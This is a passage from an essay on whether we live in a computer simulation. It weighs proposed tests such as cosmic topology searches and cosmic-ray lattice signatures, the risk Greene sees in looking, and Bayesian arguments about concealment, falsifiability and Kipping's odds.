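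### McCabe's predictions for a complete simulation

A finite world can also have no edge if it closes up on itself. McCabe argues that our universe must do this if a digital computer simulates it completely. He is discussing the physicist Frank Tipler's idea of a program that represents every property of everything in the universe, whether or not anyone is looking. McCabe derives three predictions from this idea: the universe is discrete, computable functions describe how it changes, and space is compact, meaning finite in extent and without an edge.

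The argument for discreteness starts from the fact that a computer memory of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible states. Everything in a program corresponds to some part of that memory. A continuous line has infinitely many points between any two of its points, so no finite memory can store a separate value for each one. McCabe thinks quantum computers don't avoid the problem. A quantum bit has a continuous range of states, but measuring n quantum bits gives one of only 2ⁿ results. He concludes that if space is continuous, a digital computer can't represent it exactly.

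McCabe derives compactness from how a computer could represent curved space. The standard method is to divide space into tetrahedra (solid shapes with four triangular faces) and record which ones share a face. The mathematician Edwin Moise proved that any three-dimensional space can be divided this way. But a computer can store only finitely many tetrahedra, which can't fill an infinite space. If every face is also joined to another, so that the space has no edge, it must be compact.

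This argument assumes that the program lists every piece of space separately, which programs don't always do. The Game of Life takes place on an infinite grid, and a laptop can run it by storing the positions of the live cells and treating all the others as dead. A program could also represent an infinite universe that was empty beyond some distance, or one whose distant contents followed a rule. McCabe's prediction is more secure for a universe filled with irregular matter in every direction, since recording it would take an infinite amount of data.

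He also considers whether a simulated universe could last forever. If each step of the program covers the same length of time, an endlessly expanding universe requires infinitely many steps. A simulator could avoid this by running only a finite part of the universe's history. Time would then have an edge, but nobody inside could observe it, because the program would compute nothing after the last step.

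### How space can be finite without an edge

In the arcade game Asteroids, a spaceship that leaves the right side of the screen comes back on the left, and one that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. The playing area is finite, but the ship never reaches an edge. Mathematicians call this surface a torus. It is connected like the surface of a ring doughnut, but it is flat rather than curved, so the angles of a triangle still add up to 180 degrees. A three-dimensional torus is like a room in which anyone who walks out through one wall comes in through the opposite one, and anyone who climbs through the ceiling comes up through the floor.

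Cosmologists already simulate worlds like this. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Topology of the Universe* that many simulations of the growth of galaxies take place in a cube whose opposite faces are joined, which makes it a three-dimensional torus. With the faces joined, the programmers don't have to invent what lies outside the cube.

People in such a world could in principle notice the repetition. Light from a galaxy could reach them directly and also after crossing the whole of space, so the same galaxy would appear in several directions. Recognising it would be hard, because the images would show it from different sides and at different ages. Astronomers therefore rely mainly on the cosmic microwave background, radiation released when the universe was about 380,000 years old. The part we receive now comes from a thin shell centred on us, about 28 billion parsecs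 (91 billion light years) in diameter.

Suppose that space is a torus and that the shortest way around it, through our position, has length L. At distance L we would seem to have a copy, with a shell of its own that also has diameter D. If L is less than D, the two shells overlap in a circle. We see that circle in one direction and our copy sees it in the opposite direction. But the copy is us, so our sky should contain two circles with nearly the same pattern of warm and cool spots. Their angular radius α is given by:

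cos α = L/D

If L is 80 per cent of D, the circles have a radius of about 37 degrees. A cubic torus of that size would produce three such pairs, one for each pair of opposite faces. At 98.5 per cent the radius is about 10 degrees, and when L equals D the circles vanish.

Several groups searched for matching circles in data from the WMAP and Planck satellites and found none. According to Copi and colleagues, the distance to our nearest copy must exceed 98.5 per cent of the shell's diameter, or about 90 billion light years, unless the copy is near the plane of our galaxy, where foreground radiation interferes. A more general statistical analysis by the Planck team raised the limit to about 103 per cent, but only for a few topologies. Worlds too large to produce circles can still leave faint correlations in the background radiation, and a full analysis of the Planck data might detect these out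 to about 105 per cent of the diameter.

Maps of matter could extend the search. The background radiation comes from the surface of a sphere, while surveys of galaxies and hydrogen gas cover the space inside it. In *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe*, Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026) calculate that the interior contains roughly 30 times as many independent fluctuations on the relevant scales as the surface. A perfect survey, far better than any that exists, could detect sizes up to 25 per cent larger than the background radiation can reveal, both for the cubic torus and for a version in which anyone who crosses space in one direction comes back rotated by 90 degrees.

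These limits apply only to loops that pass through our position. In some flat topologies, people elsewhere could find a loop up to six times shorter, and in one type there is no limit to how much shorter it could be.

The searches exclude some simulations. The largest box in IllustrisTNG, a well-known set of cosmological simulations, is about a billion light years across, so light could have crossed it many times. If we lived in a faithful simulation with a box of that size, astronomers should have found the repetition by now. None of these searches would detect a box several hundred billion light years across. McCabe accepts that the absence of circles can't refute Tipler's hypothesis, because the universe may be compact but too large for us to see it repeat.

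He is wrong, however, that paired circles would verify the hypothesis. They would verify only its prediction that space is compact, and an unsimulated universe could be compact too. Einstein's equations determine how space curves from place to place but place almost no constraint on its overall topology. Copi and colleagues think it very plausible, given current ideas about quantum gravity, that the universe began with a topology more complicated than that of ordinary infinite space. Similarly, some theories of quantum gravity imply that space is discrete but not that a computer produces it.

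### Why a closer match is easier to refute

McCabe's predictions apply to Tipler's simulation because it has to match the universe in every detail. If our measurements describe what the computer contains, we can use them to show that no computer could contain it. He makes the same point about the kidnapped man whose illusory world must match the one he remembers. A scenario that has to match reality more closely can be refuted from inside in more ways.

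Bostrom's simulators need only prevent people from noticing irregularities, so they could make a discrete, compact world look continuous and infinite. McCabe concludes that such illusions leave Bostrom's hypothesis without testable predictions. That conclusion holds for topology, since a simulator could draw the microwave background without any matching circles. But it goes too far if it means that no such simulation could have detectable faults, because the simulators may lack the skill to hide them or see no reason to bother.

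### A grid in the cosmic rays

Physicists who simulate the strong nuclear force replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. Their simulated worlds are a few femtometres across, and the points are a fraction of a femtometre apart. (A femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, slightly more than the radius of a proton.) In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) ask what people would notice if someone had simulated our universe in the same way.

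They assume that the simulator uses a classical computer and calculates everything from the fundamental laws of physics. They also assume that space and time form a rigid cubic grid with the same spacing everywhere. Finally, they assume an early simulation, which uses the method that needs the least computation and omits the corrections that physicists now routinely add to reduce errors caused by the grid.

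On a grid, a particle's energy depends on its direction of travel. For a massless particle such as a photon, the paper's equation reduces to:

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

Here b is the distance between neighbouring points, E is the energy, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the components of the particle's momentum along the grid's three axes, in units that set the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant to 1. At low energies, each sine and hyperbolic sine is almost equal to the quantity inside it, so the equation becomes E² = k₁² + k₂² + k₃². This is the ordinary formula, in which the direction of the momentum doesn't affect the energy.

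At high energies, the grid's effects depend on the direction in which a particle moves. A component of momentum can't exceed π/b, because a wave shorter than two grid steps is indistinguishable on the grid from a longer one. A particle moving along one axis can therefore have an energy of at most about 1.76/b. One moving along the diagonal of the cube can have the maximum momentum in all three components, which gives it an energy of about 2.63/b, roughly 50% more.

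Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles anyone has observed. Physicists expect their numbers to fall steeply at around 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, because protons above that energy lose energy by colliding with photons of the microwave background. This is the Greisen–Zatsepin–Kuzmin (GZK) cutoff, and observatories do see a decline. A grid would also impose a cutoff, at an energy of roughly 1/b, where b is the spacing between grid points. If the grid were too coarse, cosmic rays as energetic as the ones we observe could not exist. Beane and colleagues therefore conclude that 1/b must be at least about 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts, so the points are no more than about 10⁻¹² femtometres apart. Their other limits, from precise measurements of electrons and muons, are hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

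If the spacing were close to this limit, the grid would help cut off the cosmic rays, and the directions of the most energetic ones would show the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing were much smaller, collisions with the microwave background would stop the particles before the grid had a noticeable effect. Not finding the pattern therefore rules out only fairly coarse grids.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in the universe, still includes the test, describing it as a search for a GZK cutoff that varies across the sky. The best data on arrival directions come from the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina and the Telescope Array in Utah, which together cover the whole sky. In a conference paper for the two observatories, Gálvez Ureña, Anchordoqui and colleagues (2025) analysed some 3,400 of the most energetic events and found that their directions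 correlate with a catalogue of starburst galaxies, which form stars unusually fast. The correlation has a significance of 4.2 standard deviations, below the five that physicists usually require before announcing a discovery.

They also split the pattern of directions into increasingly fine components. The most significant was always the quadrupole, a higher rate around one axis or in one plane. A perfect cubic pattern can't have a quadrupole, because turning a cube by 90 degrees swaps its axes without changing its appearance, and a quadrupole would make at least one axis different from the others. The simplest cubic pattern appears two steps later, in the fourth component. The researchers' strongest hints therefore don't resemble a grid, though they were looking for astronomical sources and didn't properly search for one. A proper search would also have to allow for magnetic fields, which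 bend cosmic rays on their way to Earth.

Bostrom objects to the test because he sees little reason to suppose that superintelligent simulators would use such a crude method, when human physicists already have better ones. He also calls it "wildly computationally profligate" to cover the observable universe with a uniform grid. A grid with a spacing of 10⁻¹² femtometres would have about 4 × 10¹⁶¹ points, some 10³⁹ times the number of qubits that Aaronson thinks would be enough to describe the observable universe.

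Bostrom's objection about crude methods damages the cosmic-ray test less than he suggests. Beane and colleagues agree that probably only the earliest simulations would lack corrections, and that these corrections hide many effects of a grid. But they say the corrections would not hide the altered relation between energy and momentum or the maximum energy, which the cosmic-ray test relies on. They add that a simulator with finite resources must use a grid spacing greater than zero, so discovery always remains possible in principle. Bostrom's objection about waste is stronger because it challenges the assumption that a uniform grid exists. A shortcut simulation could generate plausible cosmic-ray records without moving any particles across a grid.

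A cubic pattern would be remarkable evidence, but it would not prove that there was a simulator, because an unsimulated universe might have a grid too. Beane and colleagues point out that physicists have shown little interest in natural grids, partly because many quantities would need very precise values to hide the grid at ordinary energies. They argue that a simulation avoids this problem. If they are right, a cubic pattern would favour a simulator over a natural grid.

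Some people have taken another difficulty with grids as evidence against a simulation. When physicists put particles such as electrons on a grid, unwanted duplicates can appear, a problem called fermion doubling. The usual remedies cause problems in simulating the weak nuclear force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Beane and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had managed to simulate that force on a grid, and assumed that somebody eventually would. The failure of known methods is a poor reason to conclude that no method exists, and a computer need not represent the world as a grid of points. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson says he cares about the simulation hypothesis as soon as someone claims it has empirical consequences, but none of the claims so far has impressed him.

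### Messages from the simulator

All these tests look for something the simulator failed to hide. A simulator who wanted people to know could tell them. Bostrom imagines a window that reads "YOU ARE LIVING IN A COMPUTER SIMULATION. CLICK HERE FOR MORE INFORMATION." He also suggests that simulators could bring a person up to the simulators' level of reality.

Chalmers describes other signs that simulators could give, besides turning the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down and revealing the source code. They could show a person private episodes from her past, along with the technology that produced them. They could show her a film of her brain connected to wires in the outside world, with a readout of her thoughts. Or they could give her the controls and let her move mountains by pressing buttons.

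Some of these would be much harder to fake than others. A window that only one person sees might be a hallucination, and someone with a projector could put the same words on a cloud. Source code would be more convincing if people could test it. Suppose the simulators handed over a program that correctly predicted the results of a million quantum measurements due the next day. According to standard physics, nobody could predict these results by ordinary means, and the chance of guessing a million yes-or-no results correctly is 1 in 2 to the power of a million.

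Even this would not prove that a computer runs the world. It would show that somebody can predict or control events that we thought unpredictable, which the wizards in Chalmers's unsimulated magical world could also do. Chalmers adds that a drug might have caused such displays, or that simulators might recently have moved the person from an unsimulated world into a temporary copy of it. In the second case, the message in the window would be true, but the person would have lived most of their life outside the simulation. He makes a similar criticism of Neo in *The Matrix*, who takes a red pill, wakes up in a pod and concludes that his old life was simulated. For all Neo knows, his old world was real and the pill put him into a simulation.

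Bostrom says observations like the pop-up window would show that we are in a simulation, while Chalmers says they would fall short of absolute proof. They disagree mostly about what counts as proof, since Chalmers also thinks such observations would probably convince him.

Beane and colleagues mention a proposal by the physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee that a creator could also write a message into the cosmic microwave background at the beginning, without intervening later. Every civilization in the universe could then look for it. Nobody has found such a message, but this is evidence only against creators who would have wanted to leave one there.

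### Reported glitches

People sometimes report faults in the world, such as an impossible coincidence or an object that vanished. Bostrom is very sceptical of these reports. Hallucinations, faulty memories, visual illusions and fraud would produce a steady supply of such reports even in an unsimulated world. He thinks that even if we are simulated, these are more plausible explanations than a fault in the program, which advanced simulators could probably hide.

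A reported glitch would deserve more attention if it left a record that other people could examine, or if someone had predicted it. Few proposed glitches meet even the second condition. Beane and colleagues suggest, not very seriously, that the cosmological constant, which describes the energy of empty space, might be a rounding error. It is tiny but not zero, as if a programmer had entered zero with too little precision. They admit nobody can test the idea at present. Without a calculation of how large the error should be, almost any small number would fit.

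### Whether looking is dangerous

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that experiments like the cosmic-ray test might cause the simulators to end our world. He compares them to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Finding no sign of a simulation would be only very weak evidence that we are not in one, since the simulator could have programmed that result, while finding clear signs might destroy the simulation's value to the people running it, which could lead them to end it.

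The danger depends on the simulators' purpose. Greene thinks a likely one is historical research. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, researchers might run a huge number of simulations with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. If the people in one simulation discovered that they were simulated and changed their behaviour as a result, their history would no longer show what would have happened in an unsimulated world. The researchers might then stop that simulation to save computing power.

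Greene argues that even a small risk of this matters because the loss would be so great, but doesn't claim that it is probable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that we are simulated, and expects an experiment to expose 1 per cent of simulations and simulators to shut down half of those. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. Greene says that physicists would need an extreme benefit to justify an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider with a 0.001 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and this risk is 50 times higher. But nobody has good evidence for any of the three figures, and someone who thinks each is a hundred times too high should put the risk at 1 in 2 billion.

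Greene also argues that an abnormal observation would show that we are in a simulation, because either it reveals a reality that is not the lowest level or the simulation's program has created an illusion. This leaves out unsimulated worlds in which the abnormality has another cause, such as a natural grid or a mistake by the experimenters. These other causes also weaken the case for shutting the simulation down, because an unsimulated civilization could wrongly come to believe that it was simulated, and historians might want to know what it would do next.

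Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) gives another reason not to worry. Every civilization probably wonders at some stage whether it is simulated, including the one the simulators want to study. A simulation that left this out would be inaccurate, and simulators who stopped their program whenever the subject came up would never finish a run. Greene accepts this for philosophical discussion, which would take the same course in simulated and unsimulated worlds. He is concerned about an experiment whose result could occur only in a simulation. A civilization in base reality might run the same experiment but would not get that result.

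Bostrom largely agrees with Greene. He says we should probably not run an experiment that could give clear evidence either way. He is reassured that such an experiment would be hard to design, because simulators could fake the results without our detecting it. The most dangerous simulators would therefore be those who watch closely enough to notice a discovery but don't prevent it. Simulators who correct mistakes by returning to a saved state might not be much safer, since the people in the abandoned run would cease to exist, even though very similar people would continue in the new one.

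The advice comes too late for cosmic rays. The Pierre Auger Observatory has been recording their directions since 2004 for ordinary astronomical reasons, and anyone with the data can look for a cubic pattern. The world's survival so far offers little reassurance, because nobody would be left to report it if the world had ended.

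## What faked evidence does to probability, and whether the hypothesis is unfalsifiable

A card dealer who can stack a deck can deal himself any five cards. A fair deal produces four aces about once in 54,000 hands, and a greedy cheat might arrange them one time in ten, so if the dealer turns over four aces, the hand favours cheating by more than 5,000 to 1. If he turns over a pair of fours, he could have arranged that too, but a greedy cheat would rarely bother, so the pair is some evidence that he isn't one. A cautious cheat who wants to keep his seat might deal himself small pairs all evening. If the other players are worried only about a cautious cheat, the pair is almost no evidence either way.

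The argument from manufactured evidence shows that a simulator could control what we observe. For example, it could have removed any matching circles from the microwave background before astronomers looked for them. But the probability that such a search would fail if we are simulated also depends on what the simulator wants.

Slate Star Codex argues that anyone able to run a universe would monitor it closely enough to learn of a planned experiment. If the simulator cared about the result, it could correct the background radiation in time or make the apparatus report the wrong data. An indifferent simulator would do neither, so an experiment in its world could still find a glitch. A reader of Aaronson's 2024 post noted that even simulators who could rewind and fix a glitch might leave it alone to learn how people react to finding one.

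Even a simulator who wants us to know we are simulated might not leave a sign. Another reader told Aaronson that such a simulator would adjust people's minds until they believed it, and that anyone who hears a voice from a burning bush should seek a psychiatric evaluation. Aaronson asked why it would make subtle changes when it could perform dramatic miracles. Neither could settle this, since nobody knows what a simulator would prefer.

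### What a designer would want

Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, discusses the same problem in arguments about whether somebody designed living things. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a competent designer would have made something better than the panda's "thumb", a crude spur of bone that pandas use to strip bamboo. Creationists replied that Gould couldn't know what the designer wanted. Sober thinks this is a good reply, but that it damages the creationists' own position, because if nobody knows what the designer wanted, the claim that a designer made the eye predicts nothing about eyes except that they exist.

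Most scientific theories also need extra assumptions before they predict anything. Astronomers can't predict when the next eclipse will be from the laws of optics alone. They also need the positions of the Sun, the Moon and the Earth, and they have evidence for those positions that doesn't come from the eclipse they are predicting. Sober says we have no comparable evidence about a designer's goals and abilities.

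He uses a logical trick to show why we can't simply invent the assumptions. Applied to simulations, the trick takes the claim that a simulator runs our world and adds the assumption "either no simulator runs our world, or Voyager 1 is still sending signals". This assumption is true because its second half is true. Combined with the claim about the simulator, it entails that Voyager 1 is still sending signals. The simulation hypothesis now seems to have predicted the signals, but it could "predict" any other known fact in the same way. Saying that the simulator must have wanted Voyager 1 to keep working has the same problem.

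We may know slightly more about simulators than about Sober's designer. Chalmers expects them to run simulations for the same kinds of reasons people do today, such as science, engineering and prediction. If they could easily simulate whole universes, they might try out many different laws of physics to see what is possible. Human behaviour is some evidence about simulators who descend from people like us, but much weaker evidence about simulators whose reality is nothing like ours.

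*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) objects that Sober's restriction on extra assumptions is too strict, because it would exclude clearly valid everyday reasoning. For example, an archaeologist who doesn't know what the notches in a bone were for can still conclude that a person carved them. Similarly, if a message appeared in front of everyone on Earth, we could reasonably conclude that somebody had put it there, even if we had no idea why. The objection helps less with ordinary days, because nothing about them calls for a designer.

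Tests also need assumptions about what a simulator can do. Houman Owhadi, a computational mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, says in Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* that nobody could detect a simulation with infinite computing power, so a test has to assume that the simulation's resources are limited. He and his colleagues have devised five variations on the double-slit experiment, a standard demonstration of quantum behaviour. They are meant to expose a simulation that saves computation by deciding results only when somebody looks. Owhadi calls the experiments conjectures and doesn't know whether they could work.

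We can refute some hypotheses about a creator's aims. Sober's example is the hypothesis that an all-powerful being's top priority was to make everything purple. Similarly, one toothache refutes the hypothesis that we live under an all-powerful simulator whose top priority is to prevent pain. Given how much suffering there is, Chalmers suspects that any creator of our world is at best morally imperfect.

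In *Does one have reason to believe the simulation hypothesis is probably true?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant asked why, if we are simulated, nobody gives us useful work. The participant argued that people would probably simulate minds to answer questions, speed up their work or keep them company, and that our simulators show no interest in any of this. Another replied that some intelligences might value simulation for its own sake and, even if they were very rare, might run most of the simulations.

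The reply is right that we should weigh different aims by how many people in our position each kind of simulator creates, rather than by how many simulators of each kind there are. Chalmers uses this principle to compare large simulations, which include most of the Earth and its billions of people, with tiny ones that might cover one person's thoughts for a few minutes. Because a large simulation contains so many more people, he thinks that if we are in a simulation, it is probably a large one, though he tentatively puts the chance of a small one at about one in ten.

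### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.20 that we are simulated, and divides it among three kinds of simulator. A concealing simulator hides every sign, a careless one doesn't check for faults, and a revealing one wants us to know. The second column of figures gives the probability that people would have seen no sign of a simulation by now.

| Kind of world | Starting credence | Chance of no sign so far | Credence after no sign so far | Credence if only concealment is left |
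|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated | 0.80 | 1 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| Concealing simulator | 0.15 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.158 |
| Careless simulator | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Revealing simulator | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 |

To take account of the evidence, we multiply each starting credence by the chance of seeing no sign, which gives 0.80, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.001. These add up to 0.971, so we divide each by 0.971 to make them add up to 1 again. The credence that we are simulated falls from 0.20 to 0.171/0.971, or about 0.176.

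If further searches keep failing, the credences in careless and revealing simulators shrink towards zero, and the total credence in a simulation approaches 0.15/0.95, or about 0.158. It falls no lower because each failed search is equally probable in an unsimulated world and under a concealing simulator, so the ratio of the credences in those two hypotheses stays at 0.80 to 0.15.

How far the credence in a simulation falls depends on what aims we assume the simulator has. If we swap two of the starting credences, so that a revealing simulator gets 0.15 and a concealing one 0.01, the credence in a simulation still starts at 0.20, but the same lack of signs now reduces it to about 0.053. In both cases a simulator could have produced exactly what we see.

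If a glitch would support the simulation hypothesis, the absence of glitches must count against it, although people sometimes suggest that it means nothing. Before looking, the person in the example should assign a probability of 0.029 to finding a sign and 0.971 to finding none. Only simulated worlds produce signs in this simple version, so finding one would raise the credence to 1, while finding none would lower it to 0.176. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.971 × 0.176 + 0.029 × 1 = 0.20. This equals the credence before looking, so one result can raise the credence only if the other lowers it. The fall from 0.20 to 0.176 is small because a sign was improbable to begin with.

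Now suppose that explorers find an edge of the world like the one in *The Thirteenth Floor*. Let the probability of this be 0.01 under a careless simulator and one in a million in an unsimulated world, where the apparent edge might be a hoax or some unknown natural boundary. Let it be zero under the other two simulators, since one would hide the edge and the other would choose a clearer sign. Multiplying by the starting credences gives 0.04 × 0.01, or 0.0004, for the careless simulator and 0.80 × 0.000001, or 0.0000008, for the unsimulated world. The odds are therefore 500 to 1 in favour of a simulation, a credence of about 0.998.

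A careless simulator had only a 1 per cent chance of showing us an edge, but that is 10,000 times the chance in an unsimulated world. The result is very sensitive to the figure for an unsimulated world. If hoaxes and natural boundaries had a one in a thousand chance of producing such an edge, the odds would be 2 to 1 against a simulation. After an apparent discovery, researchers would therefore have to put much of their effort into ruling out other explanations.

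### Which versions can be refuted

In the example, finding an edge refutes the concealing simulator as well as the revealing one. Years of failed searches can make a careless simulator as improbable as we like. But no number of ordinary days can refute the general claim that we are simulated, because a concealing simulator would give us ordinary days too. Chalmers likewise told Nautilus that only some versions of the hypothesis are testable, such as those in which the simulation has glitches or the simulators communicate with us.

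The general claim is therefore unfalsifiable in Popper's sense, but Sober points out that ordinary claims about probability are too. The statement that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads is logically consistent with any finite series of tosses, including twenty heads in a row. Popper suggested treating such a claim as false if it makes the observed result very improbable. But then we would have to treat the claim about the coin as false whatever the result, because each possible series of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576.

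Sober concludes that testing usually means comparing hypotheses. Twenty heads in a row count heavily against a fair coin if the alternative is a two-headed coin, which would land heads every time. More tosses would help decide between the two, because we should expect different results from each coin. This kind of test can't distinguish a perfectly concealing simulator from an unsimulated world, because we should expect to see the same things in either case.

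Bostrom says that if "testable" means that one simple experiment could settle the question, such as mixing two chemicals to see what colour they turn, then most theoretical science is untestable too. This is a fair answer to people who demand a decisive experiment, but it doesn't address perfect concealment, because no series of experiments could distinguish a perfectly concealed simulation from an unsimulated world.

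### When a retreat to concealment is ad hoc

Suppose a man predicts that the arrival directions of cosmic rays will show a cubic grid. A proper search finds no grid, and he says the simulator must have hidden it. His explanation is ad hoc if he gave concealment no credence before the search and adopted it only to save his hypothesis.

If he had started with a credence of 0.20 in a careless simulator and none in a concealing one, and thought a careless simulator had a 50 per cent chance of showing no grid, his credence in a simulation should have fallen to 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. If he keeps it at 0.20 by saying that the simulator is good at hiding things, he has moved credence to a concealing simulator without any evidence for one.

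If he honestly overlooked concealment, he should ask what credence he would have given it before he knew the result, and recalculate. If he decides that 0.15 of his original 0.20 belonged to a concealing simulator, the failed search still lowers his total credence from 0.20 to about 0.18.

The debate over intelligent design raises a similar problem. If scientists show that a physical process produced some complex structure, defenders of design can say that the designer acted at an earlier stage, just as a person typesets a newspaper that a mindless press then prints. If scientists explain that stage too, defenders can move the designer back again, perhaps to before the universe began. The philosopher Sebastian Lutz says that the evidence counts against creationism as it stands, and that anyone who protects it by modifying other theories makes it untestable. Defenders of a particular grid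 hypothesis face the same choice. They can accept the evidence against it, or they can make it untestable by supposing that the simulator doctored the observatory's files, and then that it edited the memories of the people who checked them.

Bostrom's appeal to concealment isn't ad hoc in this way. He suggested in 2003 that simulators could edit the brains of people who noticed an anomaly, nine years before Beane and colleagues proposed looking for a grid. We also have a reason to expect concealment that doesn't depend on failed searches, because Greene's historical researchers would want their sims to behave as if they were not simulated. Beane and colleagues' statement that a finer grid may still exist isn't ad hoc either, because they never predicted a particular spacing and used the cosmic rays only to set an upper limit on it.

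But mentioning concealment early is not evidence that simulators conceal anything. Someone who thinks that simulators would probably hide every fault also can't count the lack of faults as evidence for the simulation hypothesis. At best, their credence in concealment rises slightly as hypotheses with less careful simulators are ruled out.

### Evidence about the alternatives

Bostrom argues that we can get evidence about the simulation hypothesis without looking for signs of a simulation. If at least one of his three alternatives is true, evidence against the first two should make the third more probable. In his example, discovering a danger that destroys practically every civilization on its way to technological maturity would make extinction more probable and the other two alternatives less probable.

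Suppose somebody gives each of the three alternatives a credence of one third, and our civilization then comes close to maturity with no serious danger in sight. If this had a probability of 0.1 under the extinction alternative and 0.8 under each of the others, their credence in extinction would fall to about 0.06, and their credence in each of the others would rise to about 0.47. They would therefore become more confident that we are simulated, even though nobody had seen a glitch.

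The effect of this progress also depends on the simulators' aims. If they ended simulations that needed a lot of computing power, as Bostrom suggests they might, they would stop many civilizations close to maturity. If we therefore had only a 0.4 chance of getting that far in a simulation, instead of 0.8, the credences would be about 0.08, 0.62 and 0.31, and the same progress would slightly lower the credence that we are simulated. Bostrom's conclusion holds if simulators usually let their sims approach maturity, but he doesn't show that they would.

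Chalmers gives a longer list of what he calls sim blockers, things that could prevent sims from outnumbering everyone else. One is that simulators might avoid creating conscious sims. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that civilizations might almost universally forbid anyone to create conscious beings and put them through something as unpleasant as life on twenty-first-century Earth.

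Evidence could count for or against many of these. Chalmers thinks surgeons may start replacing neurons with artificial parts in the coming decades. If the patients kept behaving normally and didn't report that their experiences were fading, he would count this as evidence that a brain doesn't have to be biological to be conscious. This evidence would weaken another sim blocker, the claim that sims can't be conscious. A reliable finding that only living cells can produce consciousness would strengthen that claim.

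Chalmers considers a sceptic who gives only a 10 per cent chance that conscious humanlike sims are possible, and a 10 per cent chance that unsimulated beings would create many of them. If the two claims are independent and there are no other obstacles, there is a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are sims. He thinks that is high enough to take the simulation hypothesis seriously.

### Kipping's even odds

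In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, tries to calculate the probability that we are simulated. He combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations containing conscious people. The other hypothesis is that somebody does. He gives each a prior probability of one half, arguing that we have no reason to prefer either.

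If nobody runs such simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If somebody does, there is one base civilization and some number N of simulated ones, so the chance that ours is the base is 1/(N + 1). Kipping averages the two cases:

P(base) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With 999 simulated civilizations, the probability that we are in base reality is 0.5005. It never falls below one half, however many simulated civilizations there are. Kipping concludes that we are slightly more likely to be unsimulated than simulated, and that people who put the chance of being in base reality at one in a billion have assumed that the simulations exist.

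That criticism is sound, but the figure of one half comes almost entirely from the priors. Someone who was initially 90 per cent confident that nobody runs such simulations would end up slightly more than 90 per cent confident that we live in base reality. Bostrom told Scientific American that the equal priors were "rather shaky". He pointed out that one could just as well give a third to each of his original alternatives, and could get any result by dividing up the possibilities differently. If each alternative got a third, the probability that we are simulated would be about one third.

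Kipping also tries to use the fact that we haven't run any such simulations ourselves. If each civilization that runs them runs λ of them, his formula becomes:

P(base) = 1/(2 − 1/λ)

For ten simulations each, this is about 0.526, and for a thousand it is 0.50025. The reasoning is that if anyone runs simulations, the base civilization does, so a civilization that runs none can't be the base. But we know only that we haven't run any yet. A base civilization at our stage wouldn't have run any either, so the first formula suits our situation better. When the numbers are large, the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

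In the magazine interview, Kipping says that the simulation hypothesis is arguably not testable, and asks how anyone can call it science if it isn't falsifiable. He would also penalise it for being complicated, since it requires realities within realities. This penalty depends on how we measure complexity. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that many simple sets of rules, possibly much simpler than the physics we observe, could govern a universe with vast computing power. If so, a simple base reality that runs complicated simulations might need a shorter description than an unsimulated universe with our laws, but there is no agreed way to compare the two.

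### If we ran simulations ourselves

Kipping's calculation does contain a possible test. If we ever ran a simulation with conscious people in it, we would know that somebody runs such simulations, so the hypothesis that nobody does would drop to zero. Only civilizations that run simulations would then be in the same position as ours. If there are N simulated civilizations in all, and every civilization that runs any runs λ, then N/λ civilizations run them. One of these is the base, so:

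P(base) = λ/N

If there are many layers of simulations within simulations, N is much larger than λ, and we are almost certainly simulated.

In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) disputes the claim, which he attributes to Bostrom and Greene, that running or discovering many simulations must make it more probable that we are in one. In one of his examples, people in base reality create 100 simulated worlds, and each of those creates another 100, which create none. This makes 10,101 worlds, of which 101 contain simulations. Someone who knew all this, but not which world they were in, should give base reality a probability of 1 in 10,101. If they then found simulations running in their own world, that probability would rise about 100-fold, to 1 in 101.

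Kipping reaches the opposite result because he gives half his credence to the hypothesis that no such simulations ever exist, and the discovery rules that hypothesis out. For someone who already believed that they exist, the discovery would be evidence for base reality. That evidence would be stronger if, as Bostrom suggests, simulators usually stopped their sims from running simulations.

Suppose every civilization in base reality runs 100 simulations, and simulators allow only one simulated civilization in 1,000 to do the same. Ten base civilizations would run 1,000 simulations, and only one of the civilizations inside those would run its own. Among civilizations that run simulations, those in base reality would outnumber simulated ones by roughly 10 to 1. So if we ran simulations and nobody stopped us, we would probably be in base reality.

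Thomas adds that the evidence might be weaker than it sounds. Someone who discovered a secret laboratory full of computers would see the machines but could not directly observe what was happening inside them. The discovery would be strong evidence that we are simulated only if such laboratories were much more likely to appear in simulated worlds than in unsimulated ones, and Thomas sees no reason why they would be.

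### Whether an untestable version matters

When people ask Aaronson whether he thinks he is living in a simulation, he asks whether they mean one he could hope to learn about by examining the world. If they do, he wants to hear the evidence. If they don't, he says he might add the idea to his list of worries, very far down, and he doubts that it has much to do with computers. Theologians were discussing whether someone created the world long before computers existed, and he doesn't see why it should matter whether God is dreaming us or a machine is running us in Python.

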